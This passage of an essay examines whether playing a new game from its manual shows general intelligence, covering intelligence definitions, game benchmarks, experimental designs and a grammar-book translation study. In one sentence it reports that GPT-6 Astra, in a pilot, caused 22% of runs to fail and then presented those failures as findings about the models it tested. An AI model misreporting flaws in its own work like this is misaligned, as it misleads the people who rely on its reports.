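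ARC-AGI-3 provides weaker evidence about learning over tens of hours, because people spent a median of 7.4 minutes on each attempt at a game. Ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers, which take a person two to four hours each, are closer to the test that Togelius and colleagues propose, and the best models now improve over those ten playthroughs. But the models start with a rulebook, and the game is turn-based, like those in ARC-AGI-3.

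Real-time games test perception and reflexes as well as reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 is turn-based because it is meant to test reasoning instead. A model can spend minutes on a move without the grid changing, whereas in a racing game the car would crash in that time. The model also receives the exact colour of every cell as text, so it doesn't have to recognise moving objects in video.

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol completed a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. Although this is a commercial video game, it is a turn-based card game and the sequel to one the model knew well. Ying and colleagues' test included real-time games, and the best model fell far short of people even though the harness paused play every second. Those models are now out of date, and ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much can change in half a year, but those scores don't show whether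 the newer models would keep up in a real-time game.

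## Definitions of general intelligence and where reading fits

Reading a game's rules and discovering them call for different abilities. Which is better evidence of general intelligence depends on how general intelligence is defined, and researchers disagree on the definition. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces the disagreement to the early years of AI. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. McCarthy and others wanted machines that could do tasks nobody had prepared them for. Playing a new game from its manual is the kind of task McCarthy had in mind, but its role is different in each of the main definitions.

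### Legg and Hutter: success across environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, a definition meant to cover people, animals and machines. Legg and Hutter drew it from dozens of expert definitions and then expressed it mathematically.

An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. The two take turns. The environment sends an observation o and a reward r, a number that indicates how well things are going, and the agent answers with an action a. Their shared history looks like this:

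o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃ …

The agent's intelligence is its expected reward in every possible environment, with more weight on simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
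- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests rely on it too. For example, the "correct" continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

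In this framework, a manual is an observation. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses the number of heads before they settle. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins the best guess is 1, but suppose that each coin lands heads 90% of the time and that the first observation, o₁, is a text that reveals this. A player who reads it will guess 2 from the start, be right 81% of the time, and win an average of $8.10 over ten rounds. Someone without the text would probably start by guessing 1, which is right only 18% of the time, and switch after watching several tosses. The formula treats both the text and the sight of the coins as information that can help the agent earn rewards.

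Legg and Hutter left language out of their definition of intelligence on purpose. An agent has to find out its goal somehow, and with people we can simply explain it. But they thought relying on explanation assumed too much about agents in general, because explanations don't work well even on a dog or a cat. They used rewards instead, much as animal trainers use food.

The weights also make reading almost irrelevant to the score. A program that describes a game with an English manual has to produce the text as well as the game. If the text adds 1,000 bits to the program, the game with the manual has 2^(−1000) times the weight of the same game without it. The exact weights depend on the programming language, but ordinary programming languages have no short command for English prose. An agent that never learned English would therefore lose almost none of its score.

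Even so, Legg and Hutter agree with supporters of the manual claim that mastering a single game does not show general intelligence. They expected that if the rules of chess changed, the chess champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but the chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until reprogrammed. By their formula, Deep Blue is less intelligent than a simple program that only records which actions have led to reward after which observations, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

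Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, since no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

### Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skill

Chollet would measure intelligence on tasks that matter to people, because he doesn't think an absolute scale for all possible agents is useful. He would measure how efficiently a system learns these tasks instead of how well it ends up doing them, since developers can produce skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that she is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer this about a program.

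In simplified form, his definition is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The full version also gives more weight to valuable tasks and accounts for the different ways training can go. Chollet defines the other three quantities using the shortest program that does a task well enough, which I'll call the solution.

- *Priors* are the share of the information in the solution that the system has before it starts learning.
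- *Experience* is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning, added up step by step and measured on the same scale. A slow learner that needs the same information twice is charged for it twice.
- *Difficulty* is the share of the solution that is still missing if one has both the system's starting knowledge and the shortest program that would do perfectly in training.

Chollet's definitions imply that how a manual counts depends on when the system gets it, though he doesn't say so himself. A rulebook in a language model's training data counts as prior knowledge, as do rules that a programmer has built into the code. Having the rules in advance reduces the score both by adding to prior knowledge and by lowering the difficulty.

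A manual that the system first sees when it starts learning the game counts as experience, because Chollet's idea of training includes teaching. Such a manual lowers the difficulty only if the training also tests the reader on the rules, as the questionnaire did for people who read the Frostbite manual. Without such a test, a program could do perfectly in training while ignoring the text.

The table compares three systems that reach the same skill, which counts as 1. The figures are invented.

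| Where the system gets the rules | Priors | Experience | Difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data from before the test | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A manual just before first play | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Many practice games | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The system that practises needs some information repeatedly, which raises its experience. Its practice games also resemble the test games, which lowers the difficulty. The system that reads the manual does best, but the formula gives no bonus for reading itself. It favours any system that turns a little information into a lot of skill, and a manual supplies the information compactly.

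Chollet's formula ignores computing time. It therefore treats strategy advice as adding almost no information to the rulebook, since a short program with unlimited time could work out the good moves from the rules. A player who gets advice will play better with hardly any extra experience counted, so it will look more intelligent than the same player without advice. Chollet suggests that other versions of the formula could include computing time.

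Chollet would also keep manuals out of tests that compare people with machines. He thinks such tests should not depend on anything people have to acquire, including language and symbols such as arrows, because a comparison is fair only if both sides start with similar knowledge. ARC-AGI-3 follows this principle. Adults and language models can both read English, but a model has read far more about games than any person has, so a test with manuals would only partly meet his condition for fairness.

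### The AI GameStore: human games on an equal budget

Ying and colleagues also want to compare machines with people, using games that people designed for other people. They would choose games according to how likely people are to create them and pass them on, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula gives most of the weight to games that nobody would make or enjoy. Ying and colleagues propose games because games are simplified versions of real activities and prepare people for them.

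Their AI GameStore is a first step towards such a test. They started with popular games from Apple's App Store and the gaming platform Steam, and chose 100 that people can play within a few minutes and without much special knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then programmed a version of each game, and a person played it and had the model fix any problems. Each game took about half an hour to make.

The researchers recruited 106 people, who each played ten of the games for two minutes. The seven models had the same game time but took 12 to 18 times as long, because the games paused while they thought. The score for each game was

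score = 100 × model's points / median human's points

with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10,000. The overall result is the geometric mean, which punishes failures heavily. A model that scores 100 in one game and 1 in another has a geometric mean of 10, whereas the ordinary average is 50.5.

The best model's overall result of 8.5 is not typical of its scores on individual games. In 30–40% of games, models scored less than 1% of the human median. In most of the others they reached 10–30%, and in a few easy games they beat the median person. They did worst in games that required memory, planning or the discovery of hidden rules. The leading models did about as badly in games where timing hardly mattered, so slow reactions were not the main problem.

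In a later check on ten of the games, Opus 4.6 scored 12.5 with the coding tool Claude Code as its harness, compared with 5.9 for Opus 4.5 with the original harness. Ying and colleagues credit the better harness, but the newer model may also have contributed.

Every prompt in this test included a description of the game, which served as a short manual for the models. Three of the researchers rated how much each game required players to discover rules that the description left out, and the average was only about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The AI GameStore is therefore closer to a test of first play from a short manual than its emphasis on learning suggests. But all the models received the descriptions, so the results don't show how much reading them helped. Games that fit into two minutes can't have a rulebook as long as that of Pax Renaissance. A test on all human games would include many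 games with long rulebooks, so reading would be a larger part of it.

### Hendrycks and colleagues: ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that does at least as well as a well-educated adult across the whole range of mental abilities. It bases its measure of this on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of research into which mental abilities tend to go together. The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.

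Learning from a manual is not on the list, but it depends on several abilities that are. The second column of the table is an interpretation, not part of the definition.

| Ability (10% each) | Role in playing from a manual | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | Understanding the text | 6% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out good moves | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Keeping track of the rules and the position | 2% | 4% |
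| Long-term memory storage | Remembering rules and lessons for later games | 0% | 0% |

One task under memory storage comes close to learning from a manual. The system has to learn a series of steps or rules, remember them, and carry them out when someone mentions the series by name.

GPT-5 got 21 of the 40 percentage points for these four abilities and 57% overall, while GPT-4 got 8 points and 27% overall. Both models are now old. A system with full marks in these four abilities and zero in the rest would score 40%, so by this definition learning from a manual is a substantial part of general intelligence but far from all of it.

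An average also lets other strengths make up for a failure to learn from manuals. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against this, because a severe weakness in one mental ability usually impairs a person's life in general. It recommends scores that require adequate performance in every ability. With a geometric mean, for instance, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would make its total zero. Such scores suit the component claim, since a single failure brings down the whole score.

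*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes another gap in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which doesn't specify whether performing well when prompted is enough. In a test with manuals, someone else chooses the game, hands over the text and tells the player to begin, so a system that never started anything on its own could pass.

### Economic work and the breadth of what a system can learn

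OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify how a system must learn the work, so one that had learned every job in training would qualify without ever reading instructions. But employers change their procedures and explain the changes to their staff in words, so a system that couldn't learn from explanations would soon perform worse than humans.

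Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish their own "human-level AI" from "economy-level AI", the kind OpenAI's definition describes. Most well-educated adults can learn a board game in an evening, but few can also do surgery, repair lifts and draft contracts. A system that learned games from manuals as well as an educated adult might therefore fall far short of OpenAI's definition.

Other definitions focus on breadth. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels of artificial general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that these levels separate how well a system does a task from how many kinds of task it can do. Playing one game from its manual shows little breadth, and even a hundred games would show breadth only within games.

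Breadth can also mean the range of things a system can learn. Chollet calls this a system's *scope*, the set of valuable tasks that it can learn to do well enough with suitable training. Reading widens the scope because a system cannot discover some rules alone, such as those of chess on a wooden board. Manuals have a larger role in this definition than in Legg and Hutter's, but they are only one way to learn.

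#### The model car on Metaculus

A widely cited question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), explicitly requires the system to follow instructions. Under the wording recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* as of February 2026, a single system must be able to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose it, answer at least 90% of the questions in a broad test of knowledge, and do well on a further accuracy test. It must also have general robotic abilities. Given "human-readable instructions" and suitable robotic hardware, it has to assemble without help a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.

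This definition comes closest to requiring a manual, but the task differs from playing a new game. An assembly guide specifies every step, so the builder doesn't have to work out good moves, and no opponent interferes. The model being assembled doesn't have to be new to the AI system either. The question links to the publisher's assembly guides on the web, which could easily have been included in an AI system's training data. The question also requires only one successful demonstration.

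However, the task requires manual dexterity, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude because they want to measure mental rather than physical ability. A paralysed person could understand the whole guide and still fail the task. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki listed September 2032 as the forecasters' estimate for when a system would meet all the criteria.

### Four counterexamples to the strong claim

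None of these definitions equates general intelligence with learning from manuals. Someone who thinks the two are the same could reply that the definitions are wrong, so counterexamples test the claim more directly.

#### People who cannot read

Psychologists have long known that tests based on words underestimate some people. David Wechsler, who designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, thought that earlier ones put deaf people and non-native speakers at a disadvantage, so he added tasks such as completing pictures and assembling objects. John Raven's matrices, in which people continue a pattern of shapes, require no reading, yet they are among the best single measures of what mental tests measure in common.

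A defender could reply that "manual" should mean any explanation in language, including speech and signing. Someone who cannot read but learns a card game when a friend explains it would then pass. This sensible change brings the claim closer to McCarthy's idea that a program should be capable of being told things.

But some people understand hardly any language and are still intelligent. In a 2016 review, Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley described people with global aphasia, a near-total loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Many could still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what another person was thinking. The defender might say that language helped them develop these abilities earlier in life. That may be true, but it would make language a means of developing general intelligence rather than what general intelligence consists of.

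If "manual" is widened to cover any explanation and "game" to cover any task with a goal, the claim becomes that general intelligence is the ability to do whatever someone explains. That is more plausible, but it no longer has much to do with games, and it is close to the definition based on economic work.

#### Animals that learn widely

Crows, rats and apes learn to solve many kinds of problem without explanations. Their intelligence is more limited than ours, but it is general to some degree and would count toward their score under Legg and Hutter's formula. A test of learning from a manual would miss it, even in the wide sense of "manual", because most animals understand little or no language.

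The best reply is to restrict the claim to human-level intelligence. People can often follow a new instruction at once, whereas macaques need long training. Perhaps human intelligence is distinctive because people can learn what others have learned without repeating their experience. This is a serious position, but a definition based on how people differ from other animals would also have to include people's greater ability to plan ahead and reason abstractly.

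Animal research provides one good argument for using manuals in tests. Legg and Hutter note that because researchers can't explain a task to an animal, it is hard to separate learning what the task is from solving it. With a manual, a tester can explain the task first and then measure how well the player does it.

#### An agent that needs no manual

A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's formula. AIXI considers every environment that fits its history, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. It doesn't need to be told the rules of a game, or even that it is playing one, so if it is intelligent, its intelligence can't consist in learning from manuals.

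One reply is that AIXI can't be built because no computer could do the calculations. A real agent doesn't have time to discover everything for itself, so it needs a way to use other people's discoveries. This explains why reading is valuable to real agents, but it doesn't make reading part of intelligence, just as needing food doesn't make eating part of intelligence.

A better reply is that an agent that doesn't need a manual may still be able to use one. If text helps to predict rewards, AIXI will eventually learn to use it, as it would any other observation. The defender could then say that every highly intelligent agent would learn from manuals when it had the chance. This would make learning from manuals a consequence of general intelligence, which is a weaker claim than saying the two are identical. Even the weaker claim holds only for an ideal agent, since a real one could be good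 at discovering rules but bad at reading them.

#### A system that reads well but cannot improve

Unlike the other counterexamples, which involve intelligence without manuals, this one is a system that learns from manuals but seems to lack something important. The leading models of mid-2026 played Earthborne Rangers fairly well from its rulebook but hardly improved with practice. If general intelligence includes learning from experience, such a system doesn't have it, however well it reads. That would refute both the sufficiency claim and the identity claim.

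A defender could point to people with amnesia, such as Henry Molaison. After brain surgery in 1953, he could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, but he scored 112 on an IQ test two years later. He could still follow an explanation and reason about it, and few people would say that he had lost his general intelligence. By this standard, a system that plays well from a manual and forgets everything afterwards might have general intelligence too. The comparison is imperfect because Molaison had learned normally for 27 years and could still improve at some skills, such as tracing a shape in a mirror.

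Another defence of the sufficiency claim is that its test covers a wide range of games. In a long game, a player has to learn about the opponent and the position during play, so a system that couldn't learn from experience would do badly at some of the games. This defence works only if the test includes long games, unlike the AI GameStore, whose games last two minutes.

The example is also becoming outdated, since Epoch AI has found that newer models do improve at the game with practice. But reading a manual and learning from experience are still separate abilities. Leading models could read a manual months before they showed much ability to learn from experience.

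## How to measure transfer from reading to play

To show transfer from reading to play, testers have to change only the text and see whether the play changes. A high score after reading a manual doesn't prove that the reading caused it, because the player may have already known the game or faced an opponent that almost anyone could beat.

### Six conditions

Suppose testers have a new two-player game, its rulebook, and a page of advice from someone who has played it often. They can compare players under six conditions.

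| Condition | What the player gets | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| No manual | Only an explanation of how to enter a move | Starting point |
| True manual | The rulebook | Reading gain |
| One rule changed | The rulebook with one false rule | Whether the player acts on the text |
| Irrelevant text | An equally long rulebook for another game | Effects of reading anything at all |
| Rules plus advice | The rulebook and the advice | What advice adds to rules |
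| Manual plus practice | The rulebook, then a set number of games | Practice gain |

People can't forget a manual at will, so testers should randomly assign each person to only one condition for a given game. Language models are easier to test because clearing a model's input returns it to its starting state.

Let S(text, k) be a player's average score after reading a text and playing k practice games. The reading gain is then S(manual, 0) − S(no manual, 0), and the practice gain is S(manual, k) − S(manual, 0). The fifth condition adds a third measure:

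advice gain = S(manual + advice, 0) − S(manual, 0)

The score after practice equals the score without a manual plus the reading gain and the practice gain. Two players can therefore finish with the same score even if one learned mostly from the manual and the other mostly from playing.

The irrelevant text controls for any effects of reading on play that don't depend on what the text means. A scrambled manual gave the Civilization II program about half the benefit of the real one in short games. People may also concentrate better after reading any rulebook for twenty minutes. Subtracting S(irrelevant text, 0) instead of S(no manual, 0) gives a stricter measure of the gain from reading.

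#### Changing one rule

A player who relies on the rulebook should play worse when one of its rules is false. The false rule should concern the goal or the effect of a move, because the software would reveal a false rule about which moves are legal as soon as it rejected a move. Only the first game counts, because a good player will soon notice that something is wrong and stop trusting the text.

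A better version of this test uses two games, G and H, that differ in one rule, and gives each player either the right rulebook or the other game's. With g and h as the two rulebooks,

text effect = ½ × [S(G, g) + S(H, h) − S(G, h) − S(H, g)]

Suppose players average 70 and 64 with the right rulebooks, and 35 and 31 with the wrong ones. The text effect is (134 − 66) / 2 = 34 points. A player who ignored the text would score the same in each game with either rulebook, so the effect would be zero. The formula also cancels out any overall difference in how hard the games are or how clear their rulebooks are.

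#### Reading the numbers

Scores in first games vary a lot, so testers need many players or many games. In the study of Frostbite players, the reading gain was 1,492 points. Each of the two groups had more than 70 people, but combining their uncertainties still gives a 95% interval of about 760 to 2,220 points.

Gains are also hard to compare between players who start at different levels, since someone who already scores 90 out of 100 can gain only 10. One remedy is to divide the gain by the room for improvement:

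share of possible gain = reading gain / (100 − score without the manual)

On the *Witness* puzzles, Opus-5 achieved 95% of its possible gain, while Qwen3.8-27B achieved only 2%. The contrast is smaller in raw points (37.9 versus 2.1) because Opus-5 had much less room to improve.

### Two routes to the same score

Here are invented results for two systems, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Condition | System A | System B |
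|---|---|---|
| No manual, first game | 20 | 20 |
| Irrelevant text, first game | 20 | 24 |
| True manual, first game | 70 | 30 |
| One rule changed, first game | 38 | 29 |
| Rules plus advice, first game | 78 | 31 |
| True manual, after 20 games | 80 | 80 |

Both systems finish on 80 and would tie in a ranking by final score, but A gains 50 points from reading and 10 from practice, while B gains 10 from reading and 50 from practice. B's reading gain shrinks to 6 when measured against the irrelevant text. The false rule lowers A's score by 32 points and B's by only 1, so A acts on what it reads, while B seems to make little use of the rules. Advice raises A's score by 8 points and B's by 1.

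A did much better by the standard of the claim about manuals. Someone who thinks discovering rules matters more might prefer B, which improved by 50 points in twenty games. A had less room to improve, so its small gain from practice doesn't show that it learns slowly from play.

A seventh condition, practice without the manual, would help show how much the manual contributed. If B still reached 78, it hardly needed the manual. If it reached only 45, the manual must have helped it learn from its games, perhaps because a rule that meant nothing at first made sense once it came up in play. A reading gain measured in the first game misses that kind of benefit.

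### When the player already knows the game

Contamination can distort the reading gain in either direction. A model that learned the rules in training may play well without the manual, which makes the gain look too small. Or it may not recognise the game until it sees the manual, which then prompts it to recall openings and tactics it learned from other texts. This makes the gain look too large. An easy check is to give the model only the game's name and see how much its play improves.

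New games avoid the problem, but it isn't obvious what counts as new. In *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) count a game as novel only if its rules, object properties or goals are different enough that a player must build a new game model. Changing the starting positions, colours or speeds isn't enough. They would avoid games close to chess, Go or the Atari classics, where an AI system could reuse what it knows or draw on online guides.

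A game no longer tests adaptation once people and AI systems have played it for a while. Ying and colleagues therefore propose a benchmark that keeps producing new games, for instance by changing the rules, goal or number of players of an existing game, or by combining two games. People would play the new games to make sure that they are learnable and not merely strange.

Such variants are easy to make and easy for people to learn, but they bring back some of the original problem. A reader who knows the parent game may need only one sentence of the rulebook. The reading gain then measures whether the player noticed that sentence and acted on it, which is a narrower skill than learning a whole game from text. Testers should at least choose changes that make old habits lose games, as reverse tic-tac-toe does. Changing only the names achieves little, as the magic-square version of tic-tac-toe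 showed.

Ying and colleagues focus mainly on games whose rules the player has to discover, but they would include some with written instructions, demonstrations or tutorials. Running the same game with and without the instructions would measure the reading gain. Ying and colleagues would also limit the number of attempts, vary that limit, and count how many games a player needs to reach the average human score.

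One proposal is for testers to examine the player's game model as well as its score. If the player wrote its model as a program, testers can read it. If the player is a language model, they can ask it about the rules. The answers help to locate a failure, because a player that gets a rule wrong has misread or forgotten it, while one that gets it right but plays badly has trouble using it. Asking questions before the first game could improve play, so it is safer to ask them afterwards or to ask a separate group of players.

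#### A game that nobody outside knows

A benchmark can also address contamination by keeping its game secret. *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game that Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, will not identify. Software generated the puzzles by playing random games up to the middle and keeping positions with a single best move. The model receives each position as text and submits one move. To protect the secret, Epoch AI does not publish the prompt, any example positions or the models' transcripts.

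Keeping the variant secret makes it hard for a developer to train a model for the benchmark. It does less to control for general familiarity, because a model that has read a lot about the parent game still starts with an advantage. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging how unusual the variant is or how much of the rules the models are given. The secrecy may not last, since testing a commercial model usually means sending the positions to its developer's servers.

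The puzzles measure how well a model chooses a move in one position, which is only part of playing a game. A reasonable compromise for a test of transfer would be to keep a new game and its rulebook secret until the models have played, then publish everything and write another game. Outsiders could then check the work, but each game could be used only once.

### Opponents, illegal moves and harnesses

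A weak opponent hides differences between players. Chess organisations rate players on a scale where the expected share of points is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above a weak opponent should score 91% against it, and one rated 800 points above should score 99%. These scores are close even though the better player would also score 91% against the other. An opponent that is too strong also hides differences in skill, because everyone loses to it. Testers can avoid both problems by using several opponents of different strengths, including people who have just read the rules.

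Illegal moves are also hard to score. If the harness lists the legal moves or lets a player try again, the test no longer measures whether the player understood what the rules allow. If one illegal move loses the game, the test may measure little besides the ability to avoid illegal moves. Under scoring as strict as the Gardner test's, a player whose moves are legal 99% of the time would make 40 moves without an illegal one only 67% of the time. *Mystery Game Puzzles* counts an illegal move as a wrong answer, but only for that puzzle. In full games, testers could allow another try and separately report the share of first attempts that were legal.

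The harness can matter more than the choice of model. GPT-6 Astra scored either 63% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness, according to Fortune (2026). Using the same harness in every condition removes only part of its effect on the gains. A harness that deletes the oldest text may delete the rulebook mid-game, which lowers the reading gain, and one that erases notes between games lowers the practice gain. Both gains therefore reflect the model and harness together, so testers should try more than one harness before concluding that a model can't learn.

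### Comparing models with people

A comparison with people is fair only if both sides have similar information and opportunities. A language model usually has the whole rulebook in its input at every move, so people should be able to consult it while they play. Time is harder to equalise because a model can read a long manual in seconds and then spend many minutes on a move, and no single measure covers both reading and play. Testers can match the number of games and report how long each side took.

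People's earlier experience also matters. According to *Novel 3-D action video game mechanics reveal differentiable cognitive constructs*, experienced gamers can outperform novices even at games that are new to both. Students who play board games every week would therefore set a higher standard than randomly chosen adults, and a single expert would set a higher one still. Because the claim about manuals is about competence, testers need beginners with ordinary experience, and enough of them to show how much beginners vary.

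The conditions should match as well. A full comparison would give people all six conditions and set their reading gain beside the model's.

### What a grammar book taught

Even a real gain from reading doesn't show which part of the text produced it. The clearest example comes from translation. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) tested whether language models could translate between English and Kalamang using a linguist's grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. Fewer than 200 people in eastern Indonesia speak Kalamang, and there was almost no Kalamang text on the web.

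Translating between Kalamang and English using a grammar book is much like playing a new game from its manual, since both require applying a long text about something unfamiliar. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had learned the language from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. The model seemed able to learn the language's grammar from a book and use it immediately.

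Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, doubted that the grammar explanations were responsible. The book also contains more than a thousand Kalamang sentences with English translations, and nobody had tested the two parts separately. They also criticised the original test for its small sets of short, easy sentences and for a scoring method that ignored word order. The person might also have learned from the test sentences while translating them.

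They split the book into two parts, its examples (including translated words and phrases) and everything else. Then they gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model of the time. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely its translations matched the correct ones, including in word order.

| What the model read | Length in words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
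| Explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Separate word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |

Each part's contribution is measured by how far the model's score falls without it. Removing the examples from the book lowered the score by 11.8 points for translation into Kalamang and 6.9 for translation into English. Removing the explanations lowered it by 3.6 points into Kalamang and not at all into English, although they make up four-fifths of the book. After Aycock and colleagues tidied the examples and added word-by-word translations, removing the explanations lowered the score into Kalamang by only 0.7 points.

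The explanations alone still improved the scores, but this may have little to do with grammar. Across all the texts the researchers tried, scores closely followed how many of the test sentences' words appeared in the text. A word list with no grammar did better than the explanations in both translation directions. The researchers also trained a small translation program on the book's examples, and it translated into Kalamang about as well as Gemini did with the whole book.

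Results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, which the model already knew to some extent. Grammar did help a little with other tasks. When the model had to tell real Kalamang sentences from ones with rearranged words, it did best with the examples plus a standard list of the language's features, such as its word order. The book's own explanations did not help with this task either.

The study doesn't show that language models can't learn from explanations. It used Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is long out of date, and a book written to describe the language to linguists, not to teach it. Opus-5's large gain on the *Witness* puzzles suggests that recent models can use an explanation of rules very well. But the original result looked like evidence of learning grammar until someone tested the parts of the book separately, and a large reading gain in a game could be misread in the same way.

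Game manuals also mix explanations with examples. A player might copy the sample turn in a rulebook without understanding the rule behind it, as some models did with the illustrated rulebooks in LudoBench. Testers can check for this by giving some players only the rules and others only the examples. The distinction matters most for rules that rarely apply, like the tie-break in Aguilar Martín's experiment, because examples may never show them.

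### What a game score predicts

People who do well at games also tend to do well on intelligence tests, but the correlation is moderate. *The Relationship Between Game-Related Assessment and Traditional Measures of Cognitive Ability* (Bipp, Wee and colleagues, 2024) combined 52 samples with more than 6,100 adults in total and found an average correlation of 0.30, or 0.45 after a statistical correction. Even at 0.45, test scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in game scores. Games designed to measure mental ability were no more closely related to the tests than other games were. Bipp and colleagues note that practice, personality and the device used can also affect game scores.

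An AI system's skill at one game may not predict its skill at another. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, looked for a general factor in a 2015 competition in which 23 programs played 49 video games at five levels each. The programs didn't know the games in advance but could try out moves in a simulator. If some programs were better players in general, those that won one game should have tended to win the others.

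The average correlation between the game programs' results on different levels was only 0.106, and more than 40% of the correlations were negative or zero. For comparison, when the psychologist Charles Spearman studied people's results on different mental tests, he found average correlations of 0.47 in a group of normal ability and 0.78 in a group of low ability. The better game programs were no more consistent than the worse ones. Hernández-Orallo concluded that even the best of them were not really general game players.

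The true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.106. On some levels, no program won, so Hernández-Orallo added tiny random numbers to the results to calculate correlations for them. These levels can correlate with the others only by chance, which pulls the average towards zero. Most of the programs were search methods with particular strengths, so today's language models may be more consistent.

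Low correlations have a practical consequence for any test with games. If the average correlation between two games is r, the expected correlation between players' total scores on two separate sets of n similar games is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With r at 0.106, scores on two sets of ten games would correlate at only 0.54, while scores on two sets of fifty would correlate at 0.86. A ranking based on a few games could therefore change considerably if different games were used. Fifty games would give a more stable ranking, but it would still measure only skill at games of that kind.

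A single overall score can also hide important differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra led overall, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

#### From games to work

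Epoch AI has also tested leading models on tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff judged the results by the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could leave the task to the model. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

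That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work, because the points they missed may have been the hardest ones, and someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after receiving many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. However, Hong and colleagues had dropped a simpler chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try.

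Newer models did not change the overall result. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both fell short, although they lead Epoch AI's capability index and score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with their developers' own memory settings.

Near-perfect scores at unfamiliar games don't guarantee that a system can do a research organisation's work. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Games are clearly defined, since the rules determine who has won. But the employee standard is also much higher than competence at a new game. Most intelligent adults would not meet it on their first day, so the results don't count strongly against the models' general intelligence.

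To find out whether transfer from reading predicts performance at work, researchers would have to measure reading gains and work scores for the same models. Six models would be too few, because even a correlation of 0.8 among them could easily be due to chance. The most useful work tasks would come with written procedures the models had never seen, so researchers could measure a reading gain at work too.

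### Systems that learn after release

Developers and outside testers check AI systems for dangerous abilities before release. This works best if a system's abilities don't change afterwards. Epoch AI points out that a system that can learn unfamiliar tasks on the job could gain dangerous abilities after release.

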